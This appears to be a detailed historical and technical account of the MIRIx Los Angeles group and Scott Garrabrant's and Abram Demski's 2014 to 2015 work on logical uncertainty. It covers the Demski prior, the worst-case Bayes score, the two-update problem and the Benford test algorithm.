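# MIRIx Los Angeles and Scott Garrabrant's Route into MIRI, 2014 to 2015

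## How the Los Angeles group began, December 2013 to June 2014

MIRIxLosAngeles was a local research group that began meeting in April 2014 to work on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", then a common name for the problem of making advanced artificial intelligence safe for people. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski led the group. Both attended the Los Angeles meetups of Less Wrong, an online forum about reasoning whose readers took a strong interest in AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded local workshops under the name MIRIx, and the Los Angeles group became the first of them. It mainly studied logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to statements that logic already makes true or false but that nobody has yet worked out. Garrabrant joined MIRI's staff full time in December 2015.

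### MIRI in early 2014

Looking back on 2014, MIRI wrote that it had started the year with one full-time technical researcher, a set of open problems, and very few people available to work on them. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined in April. Both had come to MIRI through its workshops, which were its usual way of working with outsiders. MIRI would bring together a dozen or so mathematicians and programmers for a week to work on a problem. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists five workshops for 2013, including one in Oxford and one that lasted three weeks.

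MIRI held only one workshop in 2014, from 3 to 11 May, and its February notice (MIRI, 2014) described the participants as "all veterans of past workshops". MIRI cut back because its staff needed time to write up old results and to recruit. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), from June, MIRI said it would leave most public outreach to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere and put more into technical research. So MIRI was short of mathematicians in a year when it had no workshop for newcomers.

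### Logical uncertainty and coherent probabilities

Ordinary probability theory deals with ignorance about the world, such as which card comes next. It assumes that the reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, call this assumption logical omniscience and point out that no realistic agent satisfies it. The basic step of Bayesian reasoning is to judge how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence. Even this requires knowing what the hypothesis implies, and working that out can take more computation than anyone has.

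Their example is the googolth digit of π (a googol is 10¹⁰⁰). Nothing about the digit is random, but a person who has not calculated it, and never will, can reasonably assign a probability of one half to its being odd. The reasonable probability that it is a 7 is about 10 percent, the figure in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, provided the person has noticed, without proving it, that the digits of π occur about equally often.

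MIRI cared about this because computers are in the same position as the person with the digit. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a reasoner can know a programming language and have the full text of a program, yet not know what the program will output. They thought that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this kind, that nobody had a satisfactory theory of it, and that highly reliable artificial reasoners would need a better one.

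One way into the problem is to ask what a perfect set of probabilities would look like. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, define it with three conditions. Let P be a function that gives every logical sentence a number from 0 to 1. Then P is coherent if

- P(φ) = 1 for every provable sentence φ,
- P(φ) = 0 for every disprovable φ, and
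- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ.

The third condition is that when a sentence is split into two cases, the probabilities of the cases must add up to the probability of the sentence. Let φ be "the digit is even" and ψ be "the digit is greater than 4". Someone who treats the ten digits as equally likely gives 0.2 to an even digit above 4 (6 or 8) and 0.3 to an even digit of 4 or less (0, 2 or 4). These add up to 0.5, the probability that person gives to "the digit is even".

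Even so, that person is incoherent. A long enough calculation would settle the digit, so "the digit is even" is either provable or disprovable, and the first two conditions require its probability to be 1 or 0. By the same standard, giving a 7 the sensible probability of 10 percent is also a mistake. A coherent reasoner has, in effect, already found every proof, which no computer can do.

Coherence is still a useful goal because a program can approach it. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that much of the earlier work concerned procedures that revise their probabilities forever and are judged only by the limit. Such a procedure can easily reach 1 for the provable sentences and 0 for the disprovable ones in the limit, since it can keep searching for proofs. The difficulty lies in the sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. For those, a coherent P amounts to a weighting of possible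 completions, which are the consistent ways of marking every sentence true or false. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions in which it is true. Garrabrant and Demski were both looking for a good choice of weights, though at first neither knew that the other was.

### Two people with the same problem

Garrabrant was a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Counting With Irrational Tiles* (Garrabrant and Pak, 2014) lists UCLA's mathematics department as the address for both him and Pak. The paper counts the ways to fill a long strip of height one with tiles whose lengths may be irrational, and is unrelated to AI. His profile on a wiki for integer sequences, *User:Scott Garrabrant*, mentions a PhD in combinatorics from UCLA.

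Demski was across the city at the University of Southern California (USC). In *Logical Prior Probability*, a 2012 conference paper, Demski had already proposed a way to spread probability over logical theories. The paper lists USC's Institute for Creative Technologies in Playa Vista as an address for Demski. In July 2013 Demski went to a week-long MIRI workshop in Berkeley with seven other people. According to MIRI, part of that week's work concerned Demski's prior.

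Garrabrant knew none of this. Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, written some years later, starts in June 2013 with a first post on Less Wrong about combining different probabilities for the same event. Garrabrant reports not remembering how much of the later idea was already there. By December Garrabrant had a definite proposal, a procedure for repairing probabilities that fail to add up, and described it to Demski. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to Demski's own proposal. "He was right and his proposal was better," Garrabrant wrote.

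Garrabrant had thought of Demski as "just a smart person at my local Less Wrong meet up", and considers it luck that Demski turned out to be almost the only other person trying to do the same thing. It was luck, though the field was slightly larger than he suggests. Thirteen people attended a MIRI workshop in Berkeley from 14 to 20 December 2013, where the topics included probabilistic logic. Neither Demski nor Garrabrant is on the list of participants.

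The two knew each other in a casual setting. Less Wrong readers in many cities held regular meetups, including one in West Los Angeles on 29 January 2014. In *Meetup : West LA Meetup-indexical and logical uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2014) invited people to the upstairs wine bar of a tavern in a shopping centre, with less than five hours' warning. Newcomers needed no background. The topic was the difference between logical uncertainty and "indexical" uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where one is among several situations that all exist. For example, on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, a photon that meets a half-silvered mirror both passes through and bounces off, and the observer is uncertain only about which branch they are in. The googolth digit of π has the same value in every branch, so uncertainty about it is logical. Garrabrant expected a short discussion and then mostly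 ordinary conversation.

Garrabrant's memory is the only source for the December conversation, but that notice was written at the time. It shows that he brought logical uncertainty to the meetup within weeks of the conversation.

### The first research day, 26 April 2014

Meanwhile the two had begun trying to prove a conjecture about Garrabrant's proposal, and in April they set aside a whole day for work of this kind. They publicly invited anyone to attend, described the event as unaffiliated with MIRI, and recommended MIRI's papers as reading. They also ruled practical ways to speed up AI development off topic, which limited the day to safety theory.

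Nine people came to the Institute for Creative Technologies on Saturday, 26 April, and two more had wanted to come but could not make the date. *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop*, which Garrabrant posted within the week, reports that turnout was higher than the organisers had expected. The group worked from ten in the morning until five and then went to dinner, which MIRI paid for. MIRI's own workshop the following week also had nine participants, but all of them were experienced, while the Los Angeles group included people who were new to these problems.

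By Garrabrant's account most of the day went on "probability distributions on consistent theories", the weightings of complete theories described above. One of the nine disagreed in the comments. This attendee, who admitted to knowing little mathematics, remembered three topics that took equal shares of the time:

- finding a substitute for truth that would be weaker than provability but still useful, as a way around Löb's theorem;
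- logical versions of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that favours hypotheses with short programs, which here meant Demski's prior;
- what to do with a set of probabilities that contradict one another.

Garrabrant replied that the second and third topics both belonged under the heading in the summary, and that "majority" might have been a better word than "most". By the attendee's own count, those topics took up two thirds of the day, so they disagreed only about the wording. The first topic concerned Löb's theorem, which says that a formal system can prove "if this sentence has a proof, then it is true" only when it can already prove the sentence itself. Such a system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, or that whatever a successor with the same reasoning proves is true. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to show that a self-modifying AI will stay safe,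 and MIRI had already worked on it at a series of workshops. In the later history, Garrabrant writes that the group started in order to think about logical uncertainty, "and especially this proposal". If the attendee is right, about a third of the first meeting was spent on a different question from MIRI's list.

The attendee wrote in the comment that the others took no breaks and "furiously bashed brains against unsolvable problems". After the meeting officially ended, the hosts spent another seven hours discussing the third topic alone. Garrabrant spent most of the next day writing up an idea from the meeting, but found that it did not work.

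Garrabrant claimed no major results but called the day a success. It had introduced several mathematically able people to the subject, and the participants now had an email list. Most importantly, he thought, they left wanting to do more. The organisers decided to meet every month, probably on the first Saturday, beginning in June.

### From "Mini-MIRI" to MIRIx

The group did not yet have its name. The invitation was originally titled "Mini-MIRI", although it said that MIRI had no part in the event. The organisers changed the title after a reader commented on 20 April, six days before the meeting. In his summary, Garrabrant called the event the Southern California FAI (Friendly AI) Workshop.

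MIRI played a larger role in Demski's later account. It contacted the organisers, asked them to drop the name because it implied that MIRI was running the workshops, and suggested "MIRIx" instead. The model was TEDx, the local events that volunteers run under a free licence from the TED conferences. The comment and the message from MIRI could both have happened, but only the comment has a date, and the account of the message depends on Demski's memory.

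The dinner does show that MIRI and the organisers were in contact by 26 April. Garrabrant probably did not make the connection, since he recalls never having written to MIRI at that point, "even to apply for a workshop". Demski, who had been MIRI's guest in Berkeley nine months earlier, is more likely to have made it, unless MIRI wrote first. *History of the Development of Logical Induction* says that the two of them started "the first MIRIx" in April 2014, but MIRI did not make that name public until a month later.

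On 29 May MIRI announced the MIRIx programme, offering to fund mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who organised their own Friendly AI workshops. A workshop could be as simple as a few friends reading MIRI papers together, eating snacks, writing on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or a group could spend several days on one problem. For some first meetings MIRI would send a researcher, or have one join by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions. Apart from the visiting researcher, the Los Angeles group had done much the same in Playa Vista in April. If Demski remembers correctly, the programme's name came about because of the group. It is less clear whether the group also gave MIRI the idea of funding such workshops, because MIRI had cut its own to one a year and that was reason enough to want other people to run them.

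MIRI said on the programme's page that the spending was meant to get more people thinking about AI safety, to find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and to find researchers to hire. The page uses "AI safety" where the May announcement had "Friendly AI", so the wording may be later than 2014, but MIRI was already interested in hiring in 2014. In its March 2015 review of the previous year, MIRI described MIRIx as a key part of its pipeline for finding and developing new researchers. By then MIRIx had 14 active groups worldwide, and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. MIRI's technical staff had grown from one to four.

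## The first proposals and why they were dropped, April to August 2014

The Los Angeles group wanted to give every sentence that the axioms leave undecided a reasonable probability that a program could approximate. Demski's 2012 prior was already one solution, so any new proposal had to improve on it.

### The Demski prior

Demski builds a complete theory at random, one sentence at a time:

1. Fix a random process that produces sentences, with short ones more likely than long ones.
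2. Draw a sentence. Keep it if it is consistent with the axioms and with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence φ is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ. These probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence contradicts nothing, so the process eventually keeps it, and it never keeps a disprovable one. For any other sentence, the process eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation and rejects the other. A run that keeps φ therefore also keeps exactly one of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ", so the probabilities of those two sentences add up to the probability of φ.

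No program can carry out the second step exactly, because no general procedure can determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time, removes the latest sentence if it finds one, and ends the run once φ or its negation appears. Each new run searches for longer. Every contradiction can be found in a finite time, so runs that miss one become rare, and the share of runs that end in φ approaches the right value.

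*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013), written after MIRI's December 2013 workshop, described a weakness in Demski's prior and credited Paul Christiano, who also worked on the problem there, with noticing it. If a reasoner learns that exactly 90 percent of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated sentences are true, it should give each one a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process instead decides the sentences by fair coin flips until a tenth of the whole set has come out false, and then has to make all the rest true. Sentences with short descriptions tend to come up early, during the coin flips, so they get about 0.5, as if the simplest cases were likely exceptions to any statistical rule.

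### Projection

At the April meeting the group tried a geometric approach, which treats an assignment of probabilities as a point in a space with one coordinate for every sentence. The rules of coherence are linear equations, so the points that satisfy them form a flat surface, like a plane but with many more dimensions. One could then replace an incoherent assignment with the nearest point on that surface.

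Garrabrant wanted to project the point that gives every sentence a probability of ½, regardless of logic. The result would be a candidate answer to the group's question. A reasoner could also use the same operation on discovering that its probabilities did not fit together. No program can compute the projection, but the group had a procedure that converged to it.

The idea lasted about a day. *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop* gives Garrabrant's counterexample, which uses three sentences. If exactly one of them is true, coherence requires their probabilities to satisfy x + y + z = 1. The coordinates of (1, 1, 0) add up to 2, so moving to the nearest point on this plane subtracts ⅓ from each and gives (⅔, ⅔, −⅓). But −⅓ is not a probability. The plane extends beyond the region where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, so the nearest point on it may be outside that region.

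Garrabrant's plan started with every sentence at ½. His example starts elsewhere, but the plan's starting point can also fail if the measure of distance gives some sentences more weight than others. Suppose exactly one of four sentences is true, so their values must sum to 1, and the fourth sentence has almost no weight. The nearest point that meets this condition leaves the first three close to ½, so the fourth must be about −½.

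A commenter suggested projecting onto only the part of the surface where no coordinate is negative. Fast algorithms for this exist, and from (1, 1, 0) the answer would be (½, ½, 0). Garrabrant gave two reasons for not adopting this repair. The real problem has infinitely many coordinates, and it was unclear whether the algorithms would work there. He had also meant to reach the projection through a series of local moves, each fixing a few sentences, and he could not see how to do that once the region had edges. A theorem prover finds logical relations one by one, so a method without local moves would be of little use to a program. Neither reason ruled out the repair, but Garrabrant already had another proposal.

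### The worst-case Bayes score

Garrabrant called the second meeting for Saturday 14 June, at the same institute in Playa Vista. In the announcement, *Second MIRIxLosAngeles Meeting*, he said he expected the group to focus on how an agent should assign probabilities to logical statements and to statements about its own probability function. One reason he gave was "some recent results I have to share". These were probably about the proposal he had described to Demski in December, which he wrote up that month.

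The proposal begins with a way of scoring probabilities. Fix a positive weight μ(φ) for every sentence, with the weights adding up to 1 and long sentences getting very little. Let M be a completion, with every sentence marked true or false. The score of an assignment P in M is

Bayes(M, P) = Σ μ(φ) log₂ P(φ) + Σ μ(φ) log₂(1 − P(φ)),

where the first sum runs over the sentences true in M and the second over those false in M. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, a probability of ½ costs one point times the weight, and certainty in the wrong answer costs infinitely much. Nobody knows which completion to use, so Garrabrant judged P by its lowest score in any of them, as if an adversary chose M after seeing P. His answer to the group's question was the P whose worst score is highest.

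He worked through a small case in which exactly one of A, B and C is true, A has weight ½, and B and C have weight ¼ each.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Score if A is true | Score if B or C is true |
|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, ½ (incoherent) | −1 | −1 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −1.085 | −0.835 |
| 0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125 (Demski prior) | −0.978 | −0.894 |
| 0.3966, 0.3017, 0.3017 (Garrabrant's proposal) | −0.926 | −0.926 |

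If each probability were one third, the adversary would pick A and push the score below what a reasoner gets by ignoring logic. With Garrabrant's probabilities, the score is the same whichever option the adversary picks. These probabilities also differ from Demski's. Demski had said that the proposal was either wrong or equivalent to the 2012 prior, and this case rules out equivalence.

Garrabrant proved that a best P always exists and that there is only one. If there were two, one could construct a third by giving each sentence the geometric mean of its odds under both. Because the two differ on some sentence, the third would beat their average score by some fixed amount in every completion, so neither could have been the best.

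He also proved that the best P is coherent, although the definition does not require coherence. If P gave a contradiction a positive probability, lowering it to 0 would raise the score in every completion, including the worst. If P(φ) differed from P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), the probabilities of "not φ", "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" would not add up to 1, even though exactly one of the three is true. Garrabrant found a way to shift these probabilities so that they do, which raises the score by the same amount in every completion. A P that can be improved in either way cannot be the best one. The argument also provides a measure of how incoherent an assignment is, namely the largest gain that some other assignment could make in all completions at once. For the row of halves in the table, that is about 0.074.

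Garrabrant's older procedure repeated this shift. The procedure starts with a probability of ½ for every sentence and runs a theorem prover that produces facts of the form "exactly one of these sentences is true". Whenever the probabilities in such a list don't add up to 1, it multiplies the odds of each sentence by a factor, moving the lighter sentences further, until they do. In the small case, a single correction is enough. It changes the odds of A from 1 to 0.657 and those of B and C from 1 to 0.432, which correspond to the probabilities in the last row. Since positive odds always correspond to a probability between 0 and 1, this method cannot produce the negative numbers that ruled out the projection.

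With a whole language of sentences the corrections never end, and fixing one list can upset another. *Worst Case Bayes Open Problems* lists what remained unproved:

1. Can a program approximate the best P at all?
2. Does the correction procedure converge to it?
3. Does the procedure converge to anything?
4. Does it converge to an assignment with the same score in every completion?
5. Does the best P have the same score in every completion?

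Garrabrant expected the answer to each question to be yes, given a well-behaved theorem prover, and a yes to the fourth would have settled the rest. If the procedure converges, its limit is coherent, because the prover keeps returning to every list. No assignment can beat a coherent one by a fixed amount in all completions. If the limit also has the same score in all completions, no assignment has a higher worst score, so the limit must be the best P.

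The total score does converge, since it rises with every correction and can never pass 0. The individual probabilities might still drift forever in steps too small to affect the score much, as the errors move to ever longer sentences. A reader tried to rule this out by assuming that completions which agree on nearly everything must have nearly the same score, but then found an exception. In it, each sentence "x = k", for k = 1, 2 and so on, has a weight proportional to 2⁻ᵏ and odds of 1 to 2 raised to the power 2ᵏ, and every other sentence has probability ½. However large k gets, the completion in which x = k scores a fixed amount below the one in which x is none of these numbers, even though the weight of the sentences on which the two disagree shrinks to zero. Garrabrant had thought of the same construction at the group's latest meeting. It uses incoherent probabilities, and he did not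 know whether a coherent example existed.

By then he had drafted most of a paper. It gave three definitions of the same distribution (the best worst case, the equal scores and the limit of the corrections) but lacked the proof that they were equivalent.

### The objection from A → B

The group never found the proof. Garrabrant recalls in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that they lost interest in the proposal before August because they had noticed that observing A → B ("if A, then B") could drastically lower the probability of B.

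This is the wrong direction. A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so it holds whenever B does. By the ordinary rule for conditional probability,

P(B given A → B) = P(B) / P(A → B),

and since the divisor is at most 1, the result is never below P(B). If A and B are independent and each has probability ½, then A → B has probability ¾, and learning it raises B from ½ to ⅔. News that something would lead to B should not count against B.

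Garrabrant's proposal can break this rule because one can also update on a fact by adding it to the axioms and recomputing the best P. *The Two-Update Problem* gives an example in which A and B are simple, unrelated sentences with large weights. The four combinations (both, only A, only B, neither) have much smaller weights, and everything else is ignored. At first, each combination has a probability of about ¼. The axiom "A or B", which is equivalent to "if neither, then both", is then added. The probability of "both" ought to rise, and ordinary conditioning would raise it to ⅓, but under Garrabrant's proposal it falls almost to 0.

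The adversary causes the drop in the probability of "both". A and B must get equal probabilities by symmetry, and the adversary can choose a completion in which one is true and the other false, so the only protection is to keep both probabilities close to ½. But the axiom leaves "only B" as the sole alternative to A, so "only B" also gets about ½, as does "only A", and almost nothing remains for "both". How far it drops depends on the weights. If A and B each weigh ten times as much as each combination, "both" ends up at about 0.10, and at a hundred times as much it ends up at about 0.02.

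Demski explained in *The Two-Update Problem Part 1* why they were not satisfied with trying to avoid the problem by fixing P once, with no axioms, and conditioning on whatever one learns. A program that approximates P discovers proofs as it runs and has to update its probabilities on each one. In every proposal the two had considered, that update looked nothing like conditioning, and the same was true of Demski's own prior.

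Conditioning on the proofs themselves doesn't help either, at least in the simplest version. *The Two-Update Problem Part 2* gives every sentence an independent probability of ½ and rules out combinations of truth values as proofs exclude them. If no earlier proof has involved A, a proof that A implies B doubles the odds of B, raising its probability from ½ to ⅔, as it should. But every sentence implies and follows from endlessly many others, so its odds keep doubling and halving. Its probability can settle only at 0 or 1, and for an undecidable sentence the order of the proofs determines which. Demski later generalised the difficulty in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, which proves that for a broad class of computable distributions, someone who controls the order of the proofs can always prevent convergence.

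The Demski prior also departed from ordinary conditioning, but adding a consequence of φ as an axiom never lowered φ's probability. Garrabrant's proof compares two runs of Demski's process that use the same random draws, one of them with the extra axiom. If the run without the axiom accepts it anyway, both runs end in the same theory. If that run rejects the axiom, it also rejects φ, so adding the axiom cannot make φ less likely. In the example with A and B, the Demski prior leaves the probability of "both" at about ¼, which is less than the ⅓ given by ordinary conditioning but no lower than before.

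Garrabrant gave this comparison as his reason for abandoning the proposal, because the property was achievable and his own method lacked it. He came to regard even the original Demski prior, despite its trouble with the 90 percent rule, as much better than his own. He and Demski had already given up on the worst-case proposal when they visited MIRI in August 2014, but they presented it anyway.

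## The Benford test, August 2014 to the published paper

When Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI in August 2014, they discussed logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Paul Christiano and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the conversation turned to the probability that a very late digit of π is 0. The sensible answer is one tenth, but the theories the Los Angeles group had been studying gave no reason for it, because a program that only approaches coherence can assign any probability until it has calculated the digit.

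Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a new project to the group and called it the Benford test. He wanted an algorithm that gives good probabilities before it has computed the answers.

### A different question

Garrabrant later explained the idea in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015), a series of posts on MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Earlier approaches had all allowed some logical omniscience, and for a good reason. As the introduction explains, omniscience makes a system predictable enough to prove theorems about. The alternative is to let an ordinary program run forever and ask whether its probabilities eventually become good. At first this looks too easy, since a search for proofs eventually settles every provable or disprovable sentence. Garrabrant therefore asked harder questions as the program gets more time.

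In the group's earlier work, the sentence stayed the same while the computing time grew without limit. Under the new rules, a program gives each sentence a single probability, within a time limit that depends on the sentence's position N in a fixed list of all sentences. The sentences in the test get harder faster than the time limit grows, so the program can't calculate the answers in time. For example, one can ask whether more and more remote digits of π are 5, and check whether the program's probabilities approach one tenth.

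Garrabrant and colleagues describe the aim in everyday terms. If someone has to judge a mathematical statement quickly, and 25 percent of statements in that class have been true, they should assign it a probability close to 0.25. A theory that covers only the final, coherent probabilities leaves out this kind of reasoning.

### First digits of very large numbers

The test is named after Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 percent of the numbers start with a 1, 18 percent with a 2 and 5 percent with a 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law.

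Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The arrow notation is defined by

- 3 ↑¹ k = 3ᵏ,
- 3 ↑ⁿ 1 = 3, and
- 3 ↑ⁿ k = 3 ↑ⁿ⁻¹ (3 ↑ⁿ (k − 1)).

The sequence is 3 ↑ⁿ 3 for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first number is 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s, and people will probably never know its first digit.

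For each n, the program has to give a probability for the sentence "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1". It passes the Benford test if these probabilities approach log₁₀(2), about 0.30103, as n grows. The time limit depends on a function T(N), which may grow as fast as 3 ↑ᵏ N for any fixed k. The numbers in the test still eventually outgrow this limit, because n increases while k stays fixed.

Garrabrant's original version used the Ackermann numbers, another very fast-growing sequence. Some of these numbers are powers of 10, which always start with a 1, so the right answer was not the same for every sentence. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* switched to powers of 3 to avoid this exception.

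A program can easily cheat on the test by recognising sentences of this form and printing 0.30103, but this makes it no better at any other question. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a generalised Benford test, in which one program must find the right limit for every sequence of a similar kind, without being given the sequences or their probabilities in advance.

### Irreducible patterns

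It is difficult to define "a similar kind". Suppose that 30 percent of the sentences in a sequence are true, including every seventh sentence. Then 0.3 is a poor probability to assign to a seventh sentence, and a program that detected the pattern could do better. The right probability is 0.3 only if no quick method can find a part of the sequence with a different frequency of true sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence with this property an irreducible pattern. Let S be an infinite set of sentences, each of them provable or disprovable, and suppose that some program can recognise the members of S within the time limit T(N). Then S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that

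|r(m, W) − p| < c·k(W)·√(log log m) / √m

for every program W and every m ≥ 3 for which W picks out at least m members of S within the time limit. Here k(W) is the length of W in bits, and r(m, W) is the share of provable sentences among the first m that W picks.

The bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the frequency of heads in a long series of coin flips strays from its expected value. The paper proves that real coin flips satisfy the bound with probability 1, but they would violate it if it shrank any faster. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are so many of them that some will pick an unusual subset by luck.

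W must have a time limit. Whether a sentence is provable is not random, so a program with enough time could work out the answers and pick only the true sentences. The standard theory of algorithmic randomness generally considers every computable test and concentrates on fair coins, so the authors wrote their own definition.

### An attempt that failed

The group worked on the problem for about six months without finding anything that passed. Garrabrant later described one of the failures in detail because he found it surprising. It borrowed from Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction that favours short programs. To answer question N, the algorithm

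1. calculates the answers to the first n questions, where n is much smaller than N,
2. draws programs at random, short ones more often, until one of them quickly gives all n answers correctly, and
3. uses that program's answer to question N.

The programs may use random numbers, so one of them could answer "true" to Benford sentences 30 percent of the time. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains why this seemed promising. If a program does well in general but answers Benford sentences with the wrong frequency, a copy modified to use the right frequency is more likely to get those sentences correct. The copy's advantage grows without limit as the questions accumulate, so it eventually outweighs the penalty for the extra code.

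The flaw is in the second step, which selects programs for getting all the answers right together. A program can improve its chances by making a new answer agree with an old guess, even when the old guess contains no information.

In July 2015 Garrabrant gave an example. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2ⁿ steps to compute and that, to any faster program, looks like a flip of a coin that comes up 1 a third of the time. In the sequence to predict, the bit at each even position 2k is f(2k). The bit at each odd position 2k + 1 is 1 if f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) differ and 0 if they are equal. Two such flips differ with probability 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 4/9, so a good predictor should assign probability ⅓ to a 1 at even positions and 4/9 at odd ones.

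At position 10ᵏ, the answer is f(10ᵏ). By the time a program gets there, it has already guessed the bit at position 2k + 1, and it now has enough time to calculate f(2k + 1). If f(2k + 1) is 0, the bits at the two positions must be equal, so a program that gives two different answers must have made a mistake. Most programs that survive the second step therefore copy their old guess if f(2k + 1) is 0 and reverse it if f(2k + 1) is 1. The algorithm's probability for a 1 at these positions switches between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settles at ⅓.

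Garrabrant had first explained the failure with sentences about Benford numbers. In the comments, Demski doubted that the example worked as stated because, for instance, programs might remember their earlier answers, which would change the frequencies. Garrabrant replied with a version restricted to two families of sentences, which Demski accepted. Neither had a formal proof that the method fails on the full list of sentences. But a method that gets the simple sequence above wrong cannot be relied on to recognise pseudorandom patterns in general.

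### The algorithm of March 2015

In March 2015, Garrabrant found an algorithm that works, though he considered it "really hacky and ugly". *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* calls it BenfordLearner. It searches for a suitable class of earlier sentences to compare with the new one, rather than for one program that answers everything.

To choose a probability for sentence N, the algorithm considers every candidate P among 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Its calculation for each candidate can be pictured as a game between two players. An attacker, who wants to discredit P, chooses a program Y. A defender, who knows Y, then chooses a program X. Each program must be shorter than log N bits and pick out a class of sentences that includes sentence N.

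The algorithm next goes through the earlier sentences that belong to both classes. It runs a theorem prover on each of them for time T(N), and stops at the first one that the prover fails to settle. Let Q be the number of sentences settled, F the share of them that are provable, and K the length of a program in bits. The score is

B_N(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)) ).

The attacker Y maximises the score B_N(X, Y, P), and the defender X minimises it. The algorithm outputs the P with the lowest score when both play as well as possible, which is the P that minimises max_Y min_X B_N(X, Y, P).

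The second term in the score is another form of the bound on irreducible patterns. It compares the gap between the observed frequency and P with the gap that chance would allow. A long Y reduces this term, so the attacker gains little from a class tailored to produce an odd frequency. A long X counts directly against the defender, because the score can never be lower than K(X).

Suppose sentence N is a Benford sentence and P is 0.301. The attacker can choose a Y that accepts all sentences, whose overall frequency may be very different. The defender answers with an X that accepts only Benford sentences, and the frequency returns to about 0.301. If P is 0.5, the attacker chooses the Benford sentences first. The defender can then only narrow the class further, and every simple subset of an irreducible pattern has about the same frequency.

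To see how the score grows, let K(Y) be 10 bits, K(X) 20 bits and the observed frequency 0.301, and use natural logarithms. For P = 0.5 the gap is 0.199.

| Sentences settled | Second term | Score of P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.199 × 100 / (10 × 1.49) ≈ 1.3 | 20 |
| 10⁸ | 0.199 × 10,000 / (10 × 1.71) ≈ 117 | 117 |

After ten thousand cases, the evidence against 0.5 is still too weak to affect the score, which is just the length of X, but after a hundred million cases the evidence dominates the score. The candidate 0.301 still scores 20 with the same two programs, so the algorithm rejects 0.5 unless the defender can find a better X, which would have to be shorter than 117 bits.

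The algorithm's running time is O(T(N)·N⁴·log T(N)). It has N⁴ rounds because there are about N candidates, at most N choices each for Y and X, and up to N earlier sentences to check. Simulating a program for T(N) steps takes time proportional to T(N)·log T(N). The algorithm therefore takes somewhat more time than the programs whose patterns it can recognise.

None of this is practical, since the theorem is about what happens in the limit. A real run of the Benford test would have only two settled sentences to learn from, because the third number is already too large to compute. Both sentences are false, since 27 starts with a 2 and 3²⁷ starts with a 7.

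### Why the algorithm passes

The proof consists of two lemmas, one for each player. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, let Z be a program that recognises its members, and let sentence N belong to S.

The defender's lemma concerns the candidate P obtained by rounding p down to a multiple of 1/N. Whatever Y the attacker has chosen, the defender can reply with Z. The sentences in both classes then form a quickly selected subset of S, so by definition the gap between F and p is less than c·K(Y)·√(log log Q)/√Q. The second term of B_N divides the gap by this same expression without the c, which leaves at most c and a small allowance for rounding. So the score stays below the constant C = K(Z) + c, however large N becomes. (Both published versions print one inequality in this argument backwards, but the lines around it make the intended direction clear.)

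The attacker's lemma covers any P that differs from p by at least some fixed ε. This time the attacker chooses Z. If the defender replies with a program of C bits or more, the score is already at least C. That leaves only finitely many shorter programs. Each of them selects a subset of S, where the frequency stays close to p and therefore away from P, and the second term is at least

ε·√Q / (K(Z)·√(log log Q)) − c.

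This grows without limit as the prover settles more sentences, so it eventually exceeds C for every short program. The defender cannot keep Q small by choosing an X that accepts only a few members of S, because X must also accept sentence N. A program that accepts only finitely many members of S cannot do that once N is large enough.

So for large N, at least one candidate scores below C, and every candidate that does is within ε of p. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the output approaches p.

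### Undecidable sentences and the open questions

The theorem applies to every irreducible pattern, but nobody has proved that the Benford sentences form one. The paper assumes they do, so the algorithm passes the original Benford test only if that assumption is true. Garrabrant and colleagues did not think the choice of sequence mattered much, since any other sufficiently fast-growing sequence that follows Benford's law could replace this one.

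Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove are a more serious problem. The algorithm answers each sentence only once, so to see what it would answer for a sentence ψ with more time, the paper uses "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on, which mean the same as ψ but come later in the list, where the time limit is longer. If ψ is provable, the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the algorithm's answers approach 1. If ψ is disprovable, they approach 0. If ψ is undecidable, it is unclear whether they converge.

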